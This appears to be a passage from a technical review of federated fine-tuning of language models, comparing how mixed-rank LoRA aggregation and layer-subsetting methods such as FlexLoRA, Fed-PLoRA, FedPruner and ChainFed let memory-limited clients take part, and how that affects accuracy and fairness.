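When the strong clients held reviews with only two of the star ratings, GPT-2 lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy, but LLaMA lost only 1 to 3. LLaMA's pretraining data presumably included enough reviews for it to recognize a two-star review. Models released since then should do so at least as well. LLaMA's F1 fell more than its accuracy, dropping 8 points when the strong clients held only one- and five-star reviews. Pretraining may also help less in a clinical federation, because one hospital's abbreviations and note templates, unlike restaurant reviews, are not common on the public internet.

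Privacy noise makes the number of strong clients more important. On IID Yelp data, going from one strong client to ten raised accuracy by 1.2 points without noise and by 11.7 points with it, from 0.511 to 0.628. Each client adds its own random noise during training, and averaging cancels part of it, so the noise in the average is about a third as large with ten clients as with one. A federation that needs strong privacy therefore loses more accuracy by excluding weak clients, even if their data are no different from the strong clients' data.

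### When the remaining data are enough

Without noise or skew, Yelp accuracy nearly levelled off once 10 per cent of clients were strong. It was 0.654 with 1 per cent, 0.666 with 10 per cent and 0.674 with 40 per cent. But on PubMed, accuracy for Chemicals and Drugs kept rising, from 0.667 with 5 per cent to 0.879 with 40 per cent.

The number of texts behind these percentages may explain part of the contrast. The smallest Yelp federation (1% of clients) was a single client with 15,000 reviews, almost as many texts as the 18,000 abstracts held by the eight clients in the largest PubMed federation (40%). Reviews are shorter than abstracts, though. The Yelp task was also probably closer to what GPT-2 had learned in pretraining.

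The image tasks in *CoCoFL* follow the same pattern. With IID data, the strong third of the devices held about 3,400 examples per class on FEMNIST, 1,700 on CIFAR-10 and 170 on CIFAR-100. Excluding the other devices lowered accuracy by 0.1, 7.8 and 21.8 points, respectively. Pfeiffer and colleagues likewise attribute the FEMNIST result to redundant examples. On a set of only 12,700 chest X-rays, excluding two thirds of the devices lowered F1 from 94.1 to 68.2 even with IID data.

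The participation rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by excluding clients. A federation of large hospitals might do well with 10 per cent of its members if their patients are typical, while a federation of small clinics might need nearly all of its members. A federation can estimate the loss by training one model on half of its strong clients and another on all of them. If the second model is hardly better, more data of the same kind will not help much, although data of a different kind still might.

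### What an average hides

Overall accuracy is an average over groups of clients. If weak clients supply a share w of the test examples, it equals

A = (1 − w) A_strong + w A_weak

Suppose the weak clients' weight in the average, w, is 10 per cent. If accuracy on their data falls by 20 points, the average falls by only two, and a gain of about 2.2 points on the strong clients' data would cancel that drop. Such a gain is plausible because a model that no longer has to fit the weak clients can fit the strong ones better. In the phone study by Zanella and colleagues, leaving out cheap phones likewise hardly changed the average error but made the errors less equal.

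Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore also report accuracy for each group of devices. They compared CoCoFL with HeteroFL and FjORD, two methods that give weaker devices a narrower version of the network, in a CIFAR-10 test where the devices' data correlated with their resources.

| Method | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeteroFL and FjORD | 88% | 48% | 23% |
| CoCoFL | 79% | 70% | 68% |

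All devices took part under each method, so the methods had the same participation rate. But with HeteroFL and FjORD, the weak devices had little influence on what the model learned. In the same test, dropping the medium and weak devices gave an average accuracy of 49.9 per cent. If the strong group also scored 88 per cent in that case, the other two groups would have averaged about 31 per cent.

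The strong group scored nine points lower with CoCoFL than with the other two methods. A strong client that cares only about accuracy on its own data therefore has a reason to prefer a federation in which weak clients have little influence on the global model. Reporting scores by group shows this conflict, and the members can then decide how much accuracy to give up at one hospital to improve it at another.

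Pfeiffer, Balaskas and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Aware Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Approximate DNN Accelerators*, give a formula for the score of a group g:

group accuracy = Σⱼ s_gj aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the model's accuracy on class j, and s_gj is the share of the group's data in that class. If a model recognises 90 per cent of cats and 20 per cent of trucks, a group whose pictures are 80 per cent cats and 20 per cent trucks scores 76 per cent, and a group with the opposite mix scores 34 per cent. By the paper's definition, training is fair if the scores vary little between groups. When the researchers dropped the constrained devices, the model became strongly biased towards the remaining group and failed to represent the others.

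The formula works for groups that hold different classes, but it misses differences within a class. Two hospitals might both have urgent findings in 40 per cent of their reports but describe them in different words. The formula would give both the same score, even if the model could handle only one hospital's wording. For text, a federation therefore needs to score the model on each client's own examples.

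A federation can report the accuracy of its worst-served client, which does not depend on how the clients are grouped. However, this score is sensitive to chance. If ten clients have 50 test examples each and the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent for all of them, the lowest measured score will typically be around 71 per cent. With 500 examples each, it will be around 77 per cent.

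## Giving weak clients smaller adapters

Several methods try to include weak clients by giving them a smaller adapter to train. A LoRA adapter of rank r for a d × k weight matrix has r(d + k) trained values, so a client using rank 8 trains an eighth as many as a client using rank 64. Ideally, each client would use the highest rank its hardware allows.

FedIT and similar methods can't give weak clients smaller adapters, because their servers can only average A and B matrices of equal size. Every client therefore has to use a rank that the weakest client can manage, however much capacity the others have to spare. *Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models under Heterogeneous Tasks and Client Resources* (Bai, Chen et al., 2024) calls this the "bucket effect".

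Hu and colleagues needed only a rank of one or two on GPT-3, but harder tasks seem to benefit from a higher rank. In *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) finetuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics on a single machine. Raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased accuracy on school-level word problems from 70.3 to 74.1 per cent, but it also increased the adapter's size from 13 to 416 MB.

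Federated training may also need a higher rank than training on pooled data. In *Ravan*, Raje, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that when image models were fully finetuned with non-IID clients, the weight changes were spread over more independent directions, so a low-rank adapter would miss more of them.

A weak client can still learn a good deal at rank 1. In *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Hu and Xu (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge the sentiment of financial texts. Average accuracy was 43.3 per cent before finetuning, 50.1 per cent with every client at rank 1, and 52.2 per cent with every client at rank 8.

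### Why adapters are hard to average

For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, a rank-8 client returns a B with 8 columns and a rank-64 client returns one with 64, so the server cannot average them entry by entry.

Averaging A and B separately is also inexact when the ranks are equal, because the model uses only their product. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and one client returns B = A = 1 while another returns B = A = 3. Their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. But A and B each average 2, and the product of those averages is 4.

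The difference is the covariance of B and A across clients, so it is zero if all clients share the same A or the same B. It can be much larger than in this example. If one client has B = A = 1 and another has B = A = −1, both have the same adapter, BA = 1, but averaging the matrices separately gives zero.

Clients normally start each round from a common adapter, which keeps them from drifting that far apart. When the ranks are equal, the error seems to do little harm. Bai and colleagues found nearly identical loss curves with exact and separate averaging at rank 8. In a test by Zhang and colleagues at rank 16, both methods scored 86.9 per cent at recognising duplicate questions. Combining adapters of different ranks is harder.

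### Padding with zeros

HETLoRA, which Cho, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, fills the smaller matrices with zeros until they match the largest. In its simplest form, the server computes

B = (1/v) Σᵢ [Bᵢ 0]  and  A = (1/v) Σᵢ [Aᵢ ; 0]

for v clients, where the zeros are extra columns of B and extra rows of A. A client of rank rᵢ then receives the first rᵢ columns of B and the first rᵢ rows of A for the next round. This takes almost no computation, and each client uploads and downloads only an adapter of its own size.

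The drawback is that the average includes the zeros. Column j of B and row j of A together form one direction in which the adapter can change the weights. If only one client in five trains a direction, averaging with zeros cuts its column and its row each to a fifth, so their product shrinks to a twenty-fifth. HETLoRA also weights clients unequally and prunes ranks, which may reduce this shrinkage.

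### Rebuilding the full update

FlexLoRA, the method of Bai and colleagues, averages the products instead. The server multiplies out each client's adapter and computes

W = Σᵢ nᵢ BᵢAᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the client's number of examples. All the products are d × k matrices whatever the rank, so they line up, and the numerical example gives the correct answer of 5.

The server then has to turn W back into adapters of different sizes. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as

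W = Σⱼ σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix, and the singular values σⱼ give the terms' sizes in decreasing order. Keeping the first r terms gives the closest approximation of rank r. A rank-8 client therefore receives the eight largest terms, and a rank-64 client receives the 64 largest. In one of the paper's federations, where most clients used rank 200, the sum of the first 30 terms was within 16 per cent of the full matrix.

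The server does the extra computation, so it does not exclude weak clients, but it can delay every round. In *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*, Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured 5.0 hours for a FlexLoRA run and 0.85 hours for zero-padding. Wu and colleagues measured 98 and 94 minutes respectively on a larger model, so the delay evidently depends on the set-up.

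Bai and colleagues tested FlexLoRA on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with more than 1,600 simulated clients, each holding a different language task and using an adapter rank between 8 and 200. They scored the model on clients it had not trained on, using Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between generated and reference answers. FedIT scored 61.3 when every client used rank 8, and between 61.3 and 62.2 when combined with FlexLoRA and mixed ranks. Across three base methods and four mixtures of clients, the gain averaged 1.65 per cent, and seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant.

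Training speed improved more clearly. On a smaller set of instructions, the federation reached a given loss in 48 rounds when every client trained at rank 8, and in 15 with an even mixture of ranks. The weakest clients trained at rank 8 in both cases, so these gains come from letting strong clients do more. They don't measure how much the model gains from including weak clients.

### Stacking the adapters

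FLoRA, another method from 2024, gets the exact average without SVD. The server places the clients' B matrices side by side and their A matrices on top of each other. Multiplying the two stacks gives the sum of the separate products:

[B₁ B₂ … Bᵥ] [A₁ ; A₂ ; … ; Aᵥ] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BᵥAᵥ

In the numerical example, this is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and dividing by two clients gives 5.

The stack's rank is the sum of the clients' ranks, so the download is large. Wu and colleagues measured 580 MB of traffic per client per round for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with ten clients per round at ranks from 8 to 64, compared with 109 MB for zero-padding or FlexLoRA. A weak client with a slow connection has to download the strong clients' adapters as well as its own.

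No client could keep training an adapter of that size, so each one adds the combined update to its frozen weights and starts the next round with a new adapter, in which A is random and B is zero. The model keeps what it has learned, but the adapter has to start over every round. In several tests by Zhang and colleagues, FLoRA left the model no better than before finetuning. On one set of instructions, the model scored 33.82 in every run, the same as the untuned model, which suggests that the restarted adapters barely changed during training. The learning rate in those runs was only 0.00001, and a higher one might have helped.

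### Splitting the adapter into rank-one pieces

Fed-PLoRA, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, avoids both restarting and truncation. It treats an adapter of rank R as R separate pieces, each made of one column b and one row a:

BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_R a_R

Every client receives all R pieces. In each round, a client of rank rᵢ picks rᵢ of them at random to train and adds the rest to its frozen weights. It starts from the complete global model but trains no more parameters than an ordinary rank-rᵢ client. The server then averages each piece over the clients that trained it. It still averages a and b separately, so each piece still has the kind of error that gave 4 instead of 5.

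The random choice matters because if a rank-1 client always trained the first piece, the other pieces would never be trained on its data. In the paper's comparison, random selection beat always training the first pieces, and keeping the untrained pieces in the model beat dropping them.

The drawback is a larger download for weak clients. For BERT with R = 16, a rank-1 client downloads 0.54 MB per round instead of 0.04 MB. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with R = 8, the download is 7 MB, which is still tiny compared with the model.

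The financial test shows how much a federation can gain by mixing ranks instead of holding every client to the lowest one (the bucket effect). A third of the clients had rank 1, a third rank 2 and a third rank 8. Fed-PLoRA averaged 53.3 per cent, compared with 50.1 when every client used rank 1. FlexLoRA reached 52.4 and zero-padding 50.7, so zero-padding gained little from the strong clients' extra capacity. When every client used rank 8, the average was 52.2, slightly below Fed-PLoRA's, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

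### Freezing the outer matrices

Averaging becomes exact if all clients share the same B and A and train only something between them. Ravan, the method of Raje and colleagues, does this with several parallel adapters called heads:

ΔW = Σᵢ sᵢ Bᵢ Hᵢ Aᵢ

Here Bᵢ and Aᵢ are random matrices that stay frozen, while the clients train the small square matrix Hᵢ and the scaling factor sᵢ. Because all clients share the same Bᵢ and Aᵢ, the server can average the products sᵢHᵢ directly. A weak client trains some of the heads and keeps the rest frozen, and the server averages each head over the clients that trained it.

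The design also allows a much higher rank for the same number of trained values. A rank-8 adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 65,536 values. Ravan could use the same number for four 128 × 128 matrices, whose heads have a combined rank of up to 512. However, the frozen matrices would hold another 4.2 million values, a quarter as many as the weight matrix. A client would therefore use more memory than with ordinary LoRA, unless it can generate the frozen matrices when needed.

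With equal budgets for all clients, Ravan averaged 83.9 per cent on a language-understanding benchmark with a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 0.7 points above the next best method. Raje and colleagues tested unequal budgets only on images, where Ravan beat zero-padding and FlexLoRA in every setting. On one dataset, when the spread of budgets changed from bell-shaped to skewed towards small budgets, Ravan lost about 2 per cent of its accuracy, while the better of the other two methods lost 11 per cent. These budgets limited the number of trained values rather than memory, so the results do not show that Ravan can include clients with too little memory.

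SPRA-LoRA, from Malekmohammadi and colleagues, freezes only A. Each client draws a new random A every round and trains B, which halves both the trained values and the upload. The paper argues that A acts mostly as a random filter on the gradient, which lets more of the signal through at higher ranks. By its estimate, the ratio of signal to noise is

r/(k + 1)

so a rank-4 client's update is 32 times noisier, relative to its signal, than a rank-128 client's. Clients of different ranks therefore need different learning rates. On a set of language-understanding tasks, tuning the rate for each rank raised the average from 80.3 to 83.3 per cent.

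### Directions that only strong clients train

Averaging whole products removes the inexactness of zero-padding but not the dilution. Wu and colleagues split FlexLoRA's average by rank:

ΔW = Σₕ (Cₕ/M) ΔWₕ

Here M is the number of clients in the round, Cₕ is the number of those clients that train the h-th group of directions, and ΔWₕ is the average update from those Cₕ clients alone. If two of ten clients have rank 64 and the others at most 48, directions 49 to 64 keep a fifth of their size. The server sends out the shrunken directions in the next round. Unless the strong clients enlarge them again, they fall to 4 per cent of their original size after two rounds and below 1 per cent after three.

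The paper calls this rank collapse. It proves that the share of the update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) in directions that only some clients train shrinks geometrically, provided that those directions train less strongly and that all directions stay fixed from round to round. In real training, the directions change. If strong clients make a direction large enough, SVD moves it into the first few, which every client trains. The dilution is exact within a single round, but how much it accumulates over rounds has to be measured. In an image test with ranks from 8 to 64, nearly all the energy ended up in the first eight directions.

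The proposed remedy, raFLoRA, averages each group of directions over only the clients that trained it. With three clients of different ranks, the lowest group is averaged equally over all three, the middle group is averaged equally over two, and the highest group comes from one. raFLoRA reached 86.6 per cent accuracy on images, compared with 84.0 for FlexLoRA, and 64.8 per cent on sorting newsgroup posts by topic, compared with 63.1. With LLaMA models of three and eight billion parameters, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.5 points. In the image test, the advantage over FlexLoRA disappeared when 70 per cent of clients had the lowest rank, which is the mixture most like a federation of mainly weak clients.

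Whether dilution is an error depends on how the weak clients would have trained the directions missing from their adapters. Suppose the best size for one such direction is 1 for two strong clients and 0 for eight weak ones. The right average is then 0.2, which FlexLoRA gives because it counts an untrained direction as no change. If the best size is 1 for the weak clients too, the right average is 1, which raFLoRA gives because it counts the weak clients as agreeing with the strong ones. When clients' data are correlated with their resources, the weak clients might not have agreed, and raFLoRA would still give the strong clients' data full weight in the extra directions.

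Fed-PLoRA spreads the same bias over the whole adapter. With equal thirds of the clients at ranks 1, 4 and 16, a strong client trains every piece, a medium client a quarter of them and a weak client a sixteenth. The strong third therefore supplies about 76 per cent of each piece's average and the weak third about 5 per cent. For any one piece, the effect is the same as if weak clients joined a sixteenth as often as strong ones. Inverse-frequency weights could correct this bias but would add noise.

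A brief search of 2026 preprints found no direct measurement of this bias. In the closest test, Wu and colleagues added noise to the rank-8 clients' images. At the highest noise level, raFLoRA scored 86.6 per cent and FlexLoRA 81.5. But noise in the weak clients' data favours a method that relies on strong clients. A harder test would give weak clients clean data of a different kind and score each group separately, as Pfeiffer and colleagues did for CoCoFL.

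### Conflicting comparisons

Each paper reports that its own method is the best, and the order of the older methods differs between papers. The table shows average scores in per cent with mixed adapter ranks.

| Test | Zero-padding | FlexLoRA | FLoRA | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, BERT (Zhang and colleagues) | 73.6 | 65.3 | 47.8 | 79.9 (Fed-PLoRA) |
| Language understanding, RoBERTa (Malekmohammadi and colleagues) | 80.3 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 83.3 (SPRA-LoRA) |
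| Common sense, LLaMA-3.2-3B (Malekmohammadi and colleagues) | 76.1 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.9 (SPRA-LoRA) |
| Common sense, LLaMA-3.2-3B (Wu and colleagues) | 71.9 | 74.3 | 71.0 | 74.9 (raFLoRA) |

The lowest rank among the clients may explain some of the disagreement. FlexLoRA did badly in the first row, where a third of the clients had rank 1. In the other rows, the lowest rank was 4 or 8. Wu and colleagues found FlexLoRA very sensitive to the lowest rank. Rank collapse would predict this, because the update concentrates in the directions that all clients share, and there are few of these when the lowest rank is small.

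FLoRA's results vary most, from little better than the untuned model in the first row to level with FlexLoRA in the third. In *SDFLoRA* (2026), too, a new method beats both zero-padding and FLoRA. Because the differences depend so much on the set-up, a federation would do better to try two or three of these rules on its own data than to rely on a published ranking.

### How little memory a smaller rank saves

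The main objection to all these methods is that shrinking an adapter frees very little memory. With LLaMA2-7B, lowering the rank from 8 to 1 would add only clients that are less than 0.3 GB short of the memory they need to take part.

Measurements from the papers on mixed ranks support the objection. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Bai and colleagues used took 46.5 GB of memory at rank 200 and 34.7 GB at rank 8, so cutting the rank by 96 per cent saved about a quarter of the memory. Zhang and colleagues report that the rank-1 adapter for BERT takes up 0.04 MB, while local training takes 2,718 MB. They acknowledge that lowering the rank is not specifically a memory-saving method, and suggest combining it with methods that are.

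A lower rank also saves some time. In the financial test, a full run took 3.07 days at rank 8 and 2.41 days at rank 1, about a fifth less. That might help a client that narrowly misses a deadline, but not a phone that is a hundred times slower than a GPU.

Smaller adapters reduce communication more. At 10 megabits per second, the LLaMA2-7B adapter would take about four seconds to upload at rank 1, half a minute at rank 8, and four minutes at rank 64. The difference matters most for federations that run many short rounds.

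Mixed ranks are also useful when a task needs a rank so high that the adapter takes up substantial memory. With 16-bit weights, LLaMA2-7B needs about 15 GB at rank 8, 17 GB at rank 64 and 22 GB at rank 200. The hospital with a 16 GB Tesla T4 could barely train at rank 8, while a hospital with a 24 GB card could use rank 200. A common rank of 64 or more would exclude the first hospital, and a common rank of 8 would leave much of the second one's memory unused. A hospital with an 8 GB card could not take part at any rank, because the weights alone would not fit.

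## Giving weak clients part of the model

A client without enough memory for the global model's weights might still train a submodel, a reduced version of that model. The submodel has to be small enough for the client to train, but similar enough to the full model that the client's updates still work when the server transfers them to the full model.

FjORD (Horvath, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021) makes the network narrower. A weak client trains only the first channels of each layer, and a stronger client trains those channels plus more, so every smaller network is contained in the larger ones. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients*, argue that narrowing suits image networks better than transformers, where it can disrupt attention patterns learned in pretraining.

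Methods for language models tend to remove whole layers. A transformer layer takes in one vector per token and returns a vector of the same length, which is the input plus a correction. So if layer 7 is removed, layer 8 can take layer 6's output as its input. FedRA, a 2024 method by Su, Li and Xue, gives each client a random set of layers in every round, as many as its memory allows.

### FedPruner keeps one layer from each group

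Before designing FedPruner, Wu and colleagues tested how much each layer of LLaMA2-7B matters. Removing a single middle layer hardly changed how well the model predicted text, while removing one of the first layers or the last one clearly made it worse. But removing ten layers at once hurt the model badly under all six selection rules they tried, including choosing layers at random and dropping those that change their input least.

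FedPruner therefore looks for layers that do similar work and keeps one of each kind. On a device with room for K layers, a round goes as follows:

1. The device runs one batch of its own text through the model and compares the outputs of every pair of layers. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1.
2. It sorts the layers into K groups, so that layers with similar outputs fall into the same group.
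3. It draws one layer at random from each group, with a preference for layers that change their input more.
4. It chains the K chosen layers together, trains their LoRA adapters for ten steps and uploads the adapters.
5. The server combines the adapters for each layer over the devices that trained that layer. A layer that no device trained keeps its old adapter.

In the third step, a layer's importance σ is 1 minus the similarity between its input and its output. The device picks layer n from its group with probability

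pₙ = exp(σₙ) / Σₘ exp(σₘ)

where the sum runs over the layers in the group. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the most important layer in a group is at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely to be picked as the least important one.

A 3 GB device, for example, had room for 12 of the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B. In round 6, layers 6 to 26 formed a single group, and each of the other eleven layers had its own group. The device therefore kept the first five layers, the last six and one from the middle. By round 194, layers 1 to 5 shared one group and layers 27 to 32 shared another, so the device kept more of the middle layers.

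Weak devices therefore have little influence on some layers. With the grouping from round 6, the 3 GB device trains a given middle layer in about one of every 21 rounds it joins, while a device that holds the whole model trains that layer in every round it joins. The middle layers are therefore trained mainly on strong devices, even though every device takes part. Because the tests assigned memory at random, they cannot measure how much this matters when weak devices hold different data from strong ones.

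The first step is also hard in practice, because it runs the whole model on a device that cannot hold it in memory. The later ChainFed paper describes a solution in which the device loads a few layers, saves their outputs, deletes the layers from memory and loads the next few. The device still has to download the whole model once and keep it in storage.

The table shows average scores on the same four benchmarks as in the exclusion experiments. The last column is for training without memory limits.

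| Model | Random layers (FedRA) | FedPruner | Whole model on all devices (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA | 27.77 | 28.33 | 27.51 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40.28 | 41.99 | 40.27 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.78 | 52.08 | 48.58 |

Grouping contributed more than the preference for important layers. On the 13B model, the score fell by 2.9 points without the groups, by 1.3 without the preference and by 4.3 without either, which left it equal to FedRA's. On the 7B model, the drops were 1.2, 0.6 and 1.7 points. Choosing attention and feed-forward parts separately, instead of whole layers, added another 0.5 points on the 7B model and 0.9 on the 13B model.

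### ChainFed moves a window through the model

In FedPruner, different clients train different layers, whereas in ChainFed, by Wu and colleagues, all clients train the same few adjacent layers and then move on together to the next ones. ChainFed uses the older kind of adapter instead of LoRA.

The device runs its text through the layers before this window one at a time, removing each layer from memory once it has the output. The backward pass stops at the start of the window, so the device needs no activations from the earlier layers. It does not load the later layers. The window moves forward one layer each round and starts again after reaching the end of the model. If a 12-layer model has a three-layer window and the chain starts at layer 4, one pass of the window takes seven rounds, and layer 6 trains in three of them.

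The device cannot compute the model's real loss without the later layers, so ChainFed combines two substitutes:

loss = local loss + λ × global loss

For the local loss, the device attaches an output layer directly after the window and uses it to predict the answer. For the global loss, it passes the window's output through the adapters of the later layers, skipping the layers themselves, and then through the model's final output layer. The adapters are small enough to fit in memory and roughly approximate what the rest of the model would do. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for the other models. When the window is in its last position, the device uses only the real loss.

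The chain can start after the first layer. Before training, the devices measure how similar each layer's output is to the model's initial input, again with CKA, and the server averages their scores. The chain starts at the first layer whose average score falls below a threshold, usually 0.8. Earlier layers keep their pretrained weights, on the assumption that they handle general features of language.

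With a window of six layers, LLaMA2-7B needed less than a quarter of the memory of ordinary adapter training. Scaling the 27.1 GB profile at 32 bits by the same ratio gives about 6.3 GB, and a window of eight layers would need about 8.4 GB. The average score on four benchmarks was 40.4 with six layers and 42.6 with eight, compared with 38.1 for training all adapters on all devices.

Wu and colleagues set the window to what the weakest device can hold, which brings back the "bucket effect" seen with adapters of equal rank. If admitting one more weak phone means shrinking everyone's window from eight layers to six, the federation gains that phone's data but loses more than two points because of the smaller window.

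Reading layers from storage takes time, but the device can load the next layer while it computes the current one. One layer of LLaMA2-7B occupies 0.75 GB at 32 bits, so storage that reads 1 GB per second loads it in under a second. Running a full batch of 8,192 tokens through that layer takes about 3.3 × 10¹² operations, or at least three seconds on a high-end phone. Loading should therefore add little delay for large batches.

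Ablation tests removed one part of ChainFed at a time, and each removal lowered accuracy. On two datasets with BERT, the full method averaged 88.0 per cent accuracy. Training one layer at a time instead of overlapping windows lowered this to 76.1, removing the global loss lowered it to 74.5, and starting the chain at the first layer lowered it to 80.8. Ordinary adapter training on all devices averaged 86.2 on the same tests, so ChainFed beat it only with all three parts.

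### Methods that skip layers but still load them

Some methods train only part of the model but keep all of its weights in memory. They help clients that have enough memory for the weights but not for the activations, which is common with large batches or 4-bit weights.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-pilot*, worked out which activations a client saves by freezing some of its LoRA adapters. Backpropagation uses some activations to calculate the gradients of a layer's own adapter. It uses others to carry the gradient back through the layer's non-linear functions to earlier layers. Freezing an adapter removes the need for the first kind only. The client must still store the second kind for every layer from the earliest trained adapter onwards. If J is the set of layers whose adapters train, activation memory is

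Σ dⱼ (over j in J) + Σ sⱼ (over all j ≥ min J)

where dⱼ and sⱼ are the sizes of the two kinds in layer j. Suppose a model has 12 layers and every dⱼ and sⱼ is one unit. Training all adapters takes 24 units, training only the first takes 13, and training only the last takes 2.

Fed-pilot treats the choice of adapters as a knapsack problem, in which each client looks for the most valuable set that fits in its memory. An adapter's value depends on the size of its gradients on a sample of the client's data and on recent averages from other clients. On CIFAR-100 photographs with IID data, this method gave 80.1 per cent accuracy. Training as many of the last adapters as would fit gave 76.4, random adapters gave 72.6, and the first adapters gave 53.4. The choice mattered much less on a collection of language tasks with a one-billion-parameter model, where all four rules scored between 58.1 and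 58.7 on IID data.

Even the weakest clients in these tests were fairly powerful, with 24 GB of GPU memory for the small models and 32 GB for those with over a billion parameters. The image model has 86 million parameters, which take about 0.3 GB at 32 bits each, so most of its memory use probably came from large batches. Smaller batches might have let the same clients take part without any new method.

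*Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Layer Dropout* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes DropPEFT, which skips random layers for each batch of text. A skipped layer passes its input on unchanged, so the client does less computation in both the forward and backward passes and stores fewer activations. Fed-pilot, by contrast, still runs the forward pass through every layer. Wang and colleagues recommend skipping later layers more often, because early layers extract basic features that later ones build on. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia Jetson AGX board, DropPEFT used 11.2 GB of memory and 30 minutes of computation per round, compared with 18.7 GB and 56 minutes for ordinary LoRA.

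DropPEFT also scored higher than its competitors, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to a separate feature that lets each device keep some layers private. On a test of recognising duplicate questions, moving from mild to strong data heterogeneity lowered DropPEFT's score by 4.8 points with private layers and 14.3 without them. Wang and colleagues tested each device's model on data similar to the device's own, which favours personalised models. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that skipping layers produces a better global model.

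*FLAME* (2025) is designed for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. FLAME keeps the LoRA matrices at full size and instead lets weak clients activate fewer experts. It rescales the output to make up for the missing experts, and the server accounts for how often each client used each expert when averaging. A client that activates one expert per token instead of two roughly halves the computation in these networks. But different tokens use different experts, so the client must still hold all of them in memory or keep fetching them from storage.

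### Compressing every layer

The server can give weak clients a compressed version of the model instead of leaving layers out. In FedBiOT (2024), clients finetune a small part of the compressed model, and the server then uses that part in the full model.

FedSLM, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026, compresses weight matrices with SVD, the technique that FlexLoRA applies to adapters. It approximates an m × n matrix W by a product UV, where U is m × r and V is r × n. The client stores r(m + n) values instead of mn, which saves memory on a 4096 × 4096 matrix if r is below 2,048. The client keeps U and V frozen and trains a small r × r matrix Σ between them. The layer computes UΣV, which equals UV at first because Σ starts as the identity.

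Clients with the same r can average their Σ matrices directly. After the last round, the server multiplies out UΣV for each group of clients, which gives matrices of the original size, and averages these across the groups. The result contains compression errors as well as what the clients learned, so the server uses it only as a teacher for the original, uncompressed model. The server trains that model on unlabelled text, partly to imitate the teacher and partly to follow its own confident predictions, so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

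Compression cut the memory for LLaMA2-7B from 13.5 GB to 6.8 or 7.8 GB, depending on r, not counting activations. Storing the whole model at 4 bits (3.1 GB) would save more.

Zhu and colleagues tested FedSLM with ten clients, only three of which could hold the full model. On nine benchmarks with IID data, it averaged 71.0 per cent, against 64.0 for ordinary LoRA with FedAvg. Ordinary LoRA trained on the three strong clients alone, while FedSLM used all ten and also retrained the model on the server, so the 7-point gap reflects both differences. One benchmark, on choosing the right ending for a short description, accounts for 2.2 of the seven points. FedSLM scored 80.2 on it with the 7B model but only 68.0 with the 13B model, a difference that is hard to explain by the inclusion of weak clients.

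FedBiOT also used all ten clients but averaged 60.6, below ordinary LoRA with three clients. The ranking was the same with non-IID data and with the 13B model. Zhu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and may not have found the best settings for each. Still, the result suggests that the compression can hurt more than including seven more clients helps.

### Gains that do not come from inclusion

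Both FedPruner and ChainFed beat ordinary training that included all devices. On LLaMA2-13B, FedPruner scored 3.5 points higher. More data cannot explain this, because the ordinary method also trained on every device's data. In another test, every device had a quarter of the memory the full model needs. FedPruner scored 50.6, still two points above ordinary LoRA without memory limits.

Wu and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers disturbs less of what the model learned in pretraining, and the ChainFed results support this. With DistilBERT, ChainFed was 1.1 to 2.6 points less accurate than ordinary adapter training on all devices when the chain covered every layer, but 1.6 to 3.3 points more accurate with the lower layers frozen. A federation of only strong clients could freeze those layers too, without sliding windows, so a fairer baseline would be ordinary adapter training on all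 devices with the same layers frozen.

To isolate the value of inclusion, researchers would have to run the same method with and without the weak clients. For LLaMA2-7B, the FedPruner paper provides three of the four scores that such a comparison needs:

| Method | The 15% of devices able to train the whole model | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| FedPruner | not reported | 42.0 |

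With ordinary LoRA, including the other devices raises the score by 3.7 points. If FedPruner scored 38.3 on the able devices alone, including the others would add the same 3.7 points. If it scored 41, including them would add only one point, and most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA would come from how FedPruner trains. In the missing run, the able devices should train submodels of the same sizes as the whole federation does and perform the same number of updates. Otherwise the comparison would again change more than the set of clients.

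Fed-pilot comes closer to this test. Clients with enough memory can train every adapter, so running Fed-pilot on strong clients alone would be almost the same as running ordinary LoRA on them. Zhang and colleagues included that baseline. The table shows F1 for sorting contract clauses and Rouge-L for the other two tasks.

| Task | Data | Strong clients only | All clients (Fed-pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
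| Contract clauses, BERT | IID | 60.8 | 63.2 |
| Contract clauses, BERT | non-IID | 43.9 | 56.3 |
| Mixed language tasks, 1 billion parameters | IID | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Mixed language tasks, 1 billion parameters | non-IID | 42.8 | 59.3 |
| Following instructions, OPT-1.3B | IID | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| Following instructions, OPT-1.3B | non-IID | 57.5 | 59.4 |

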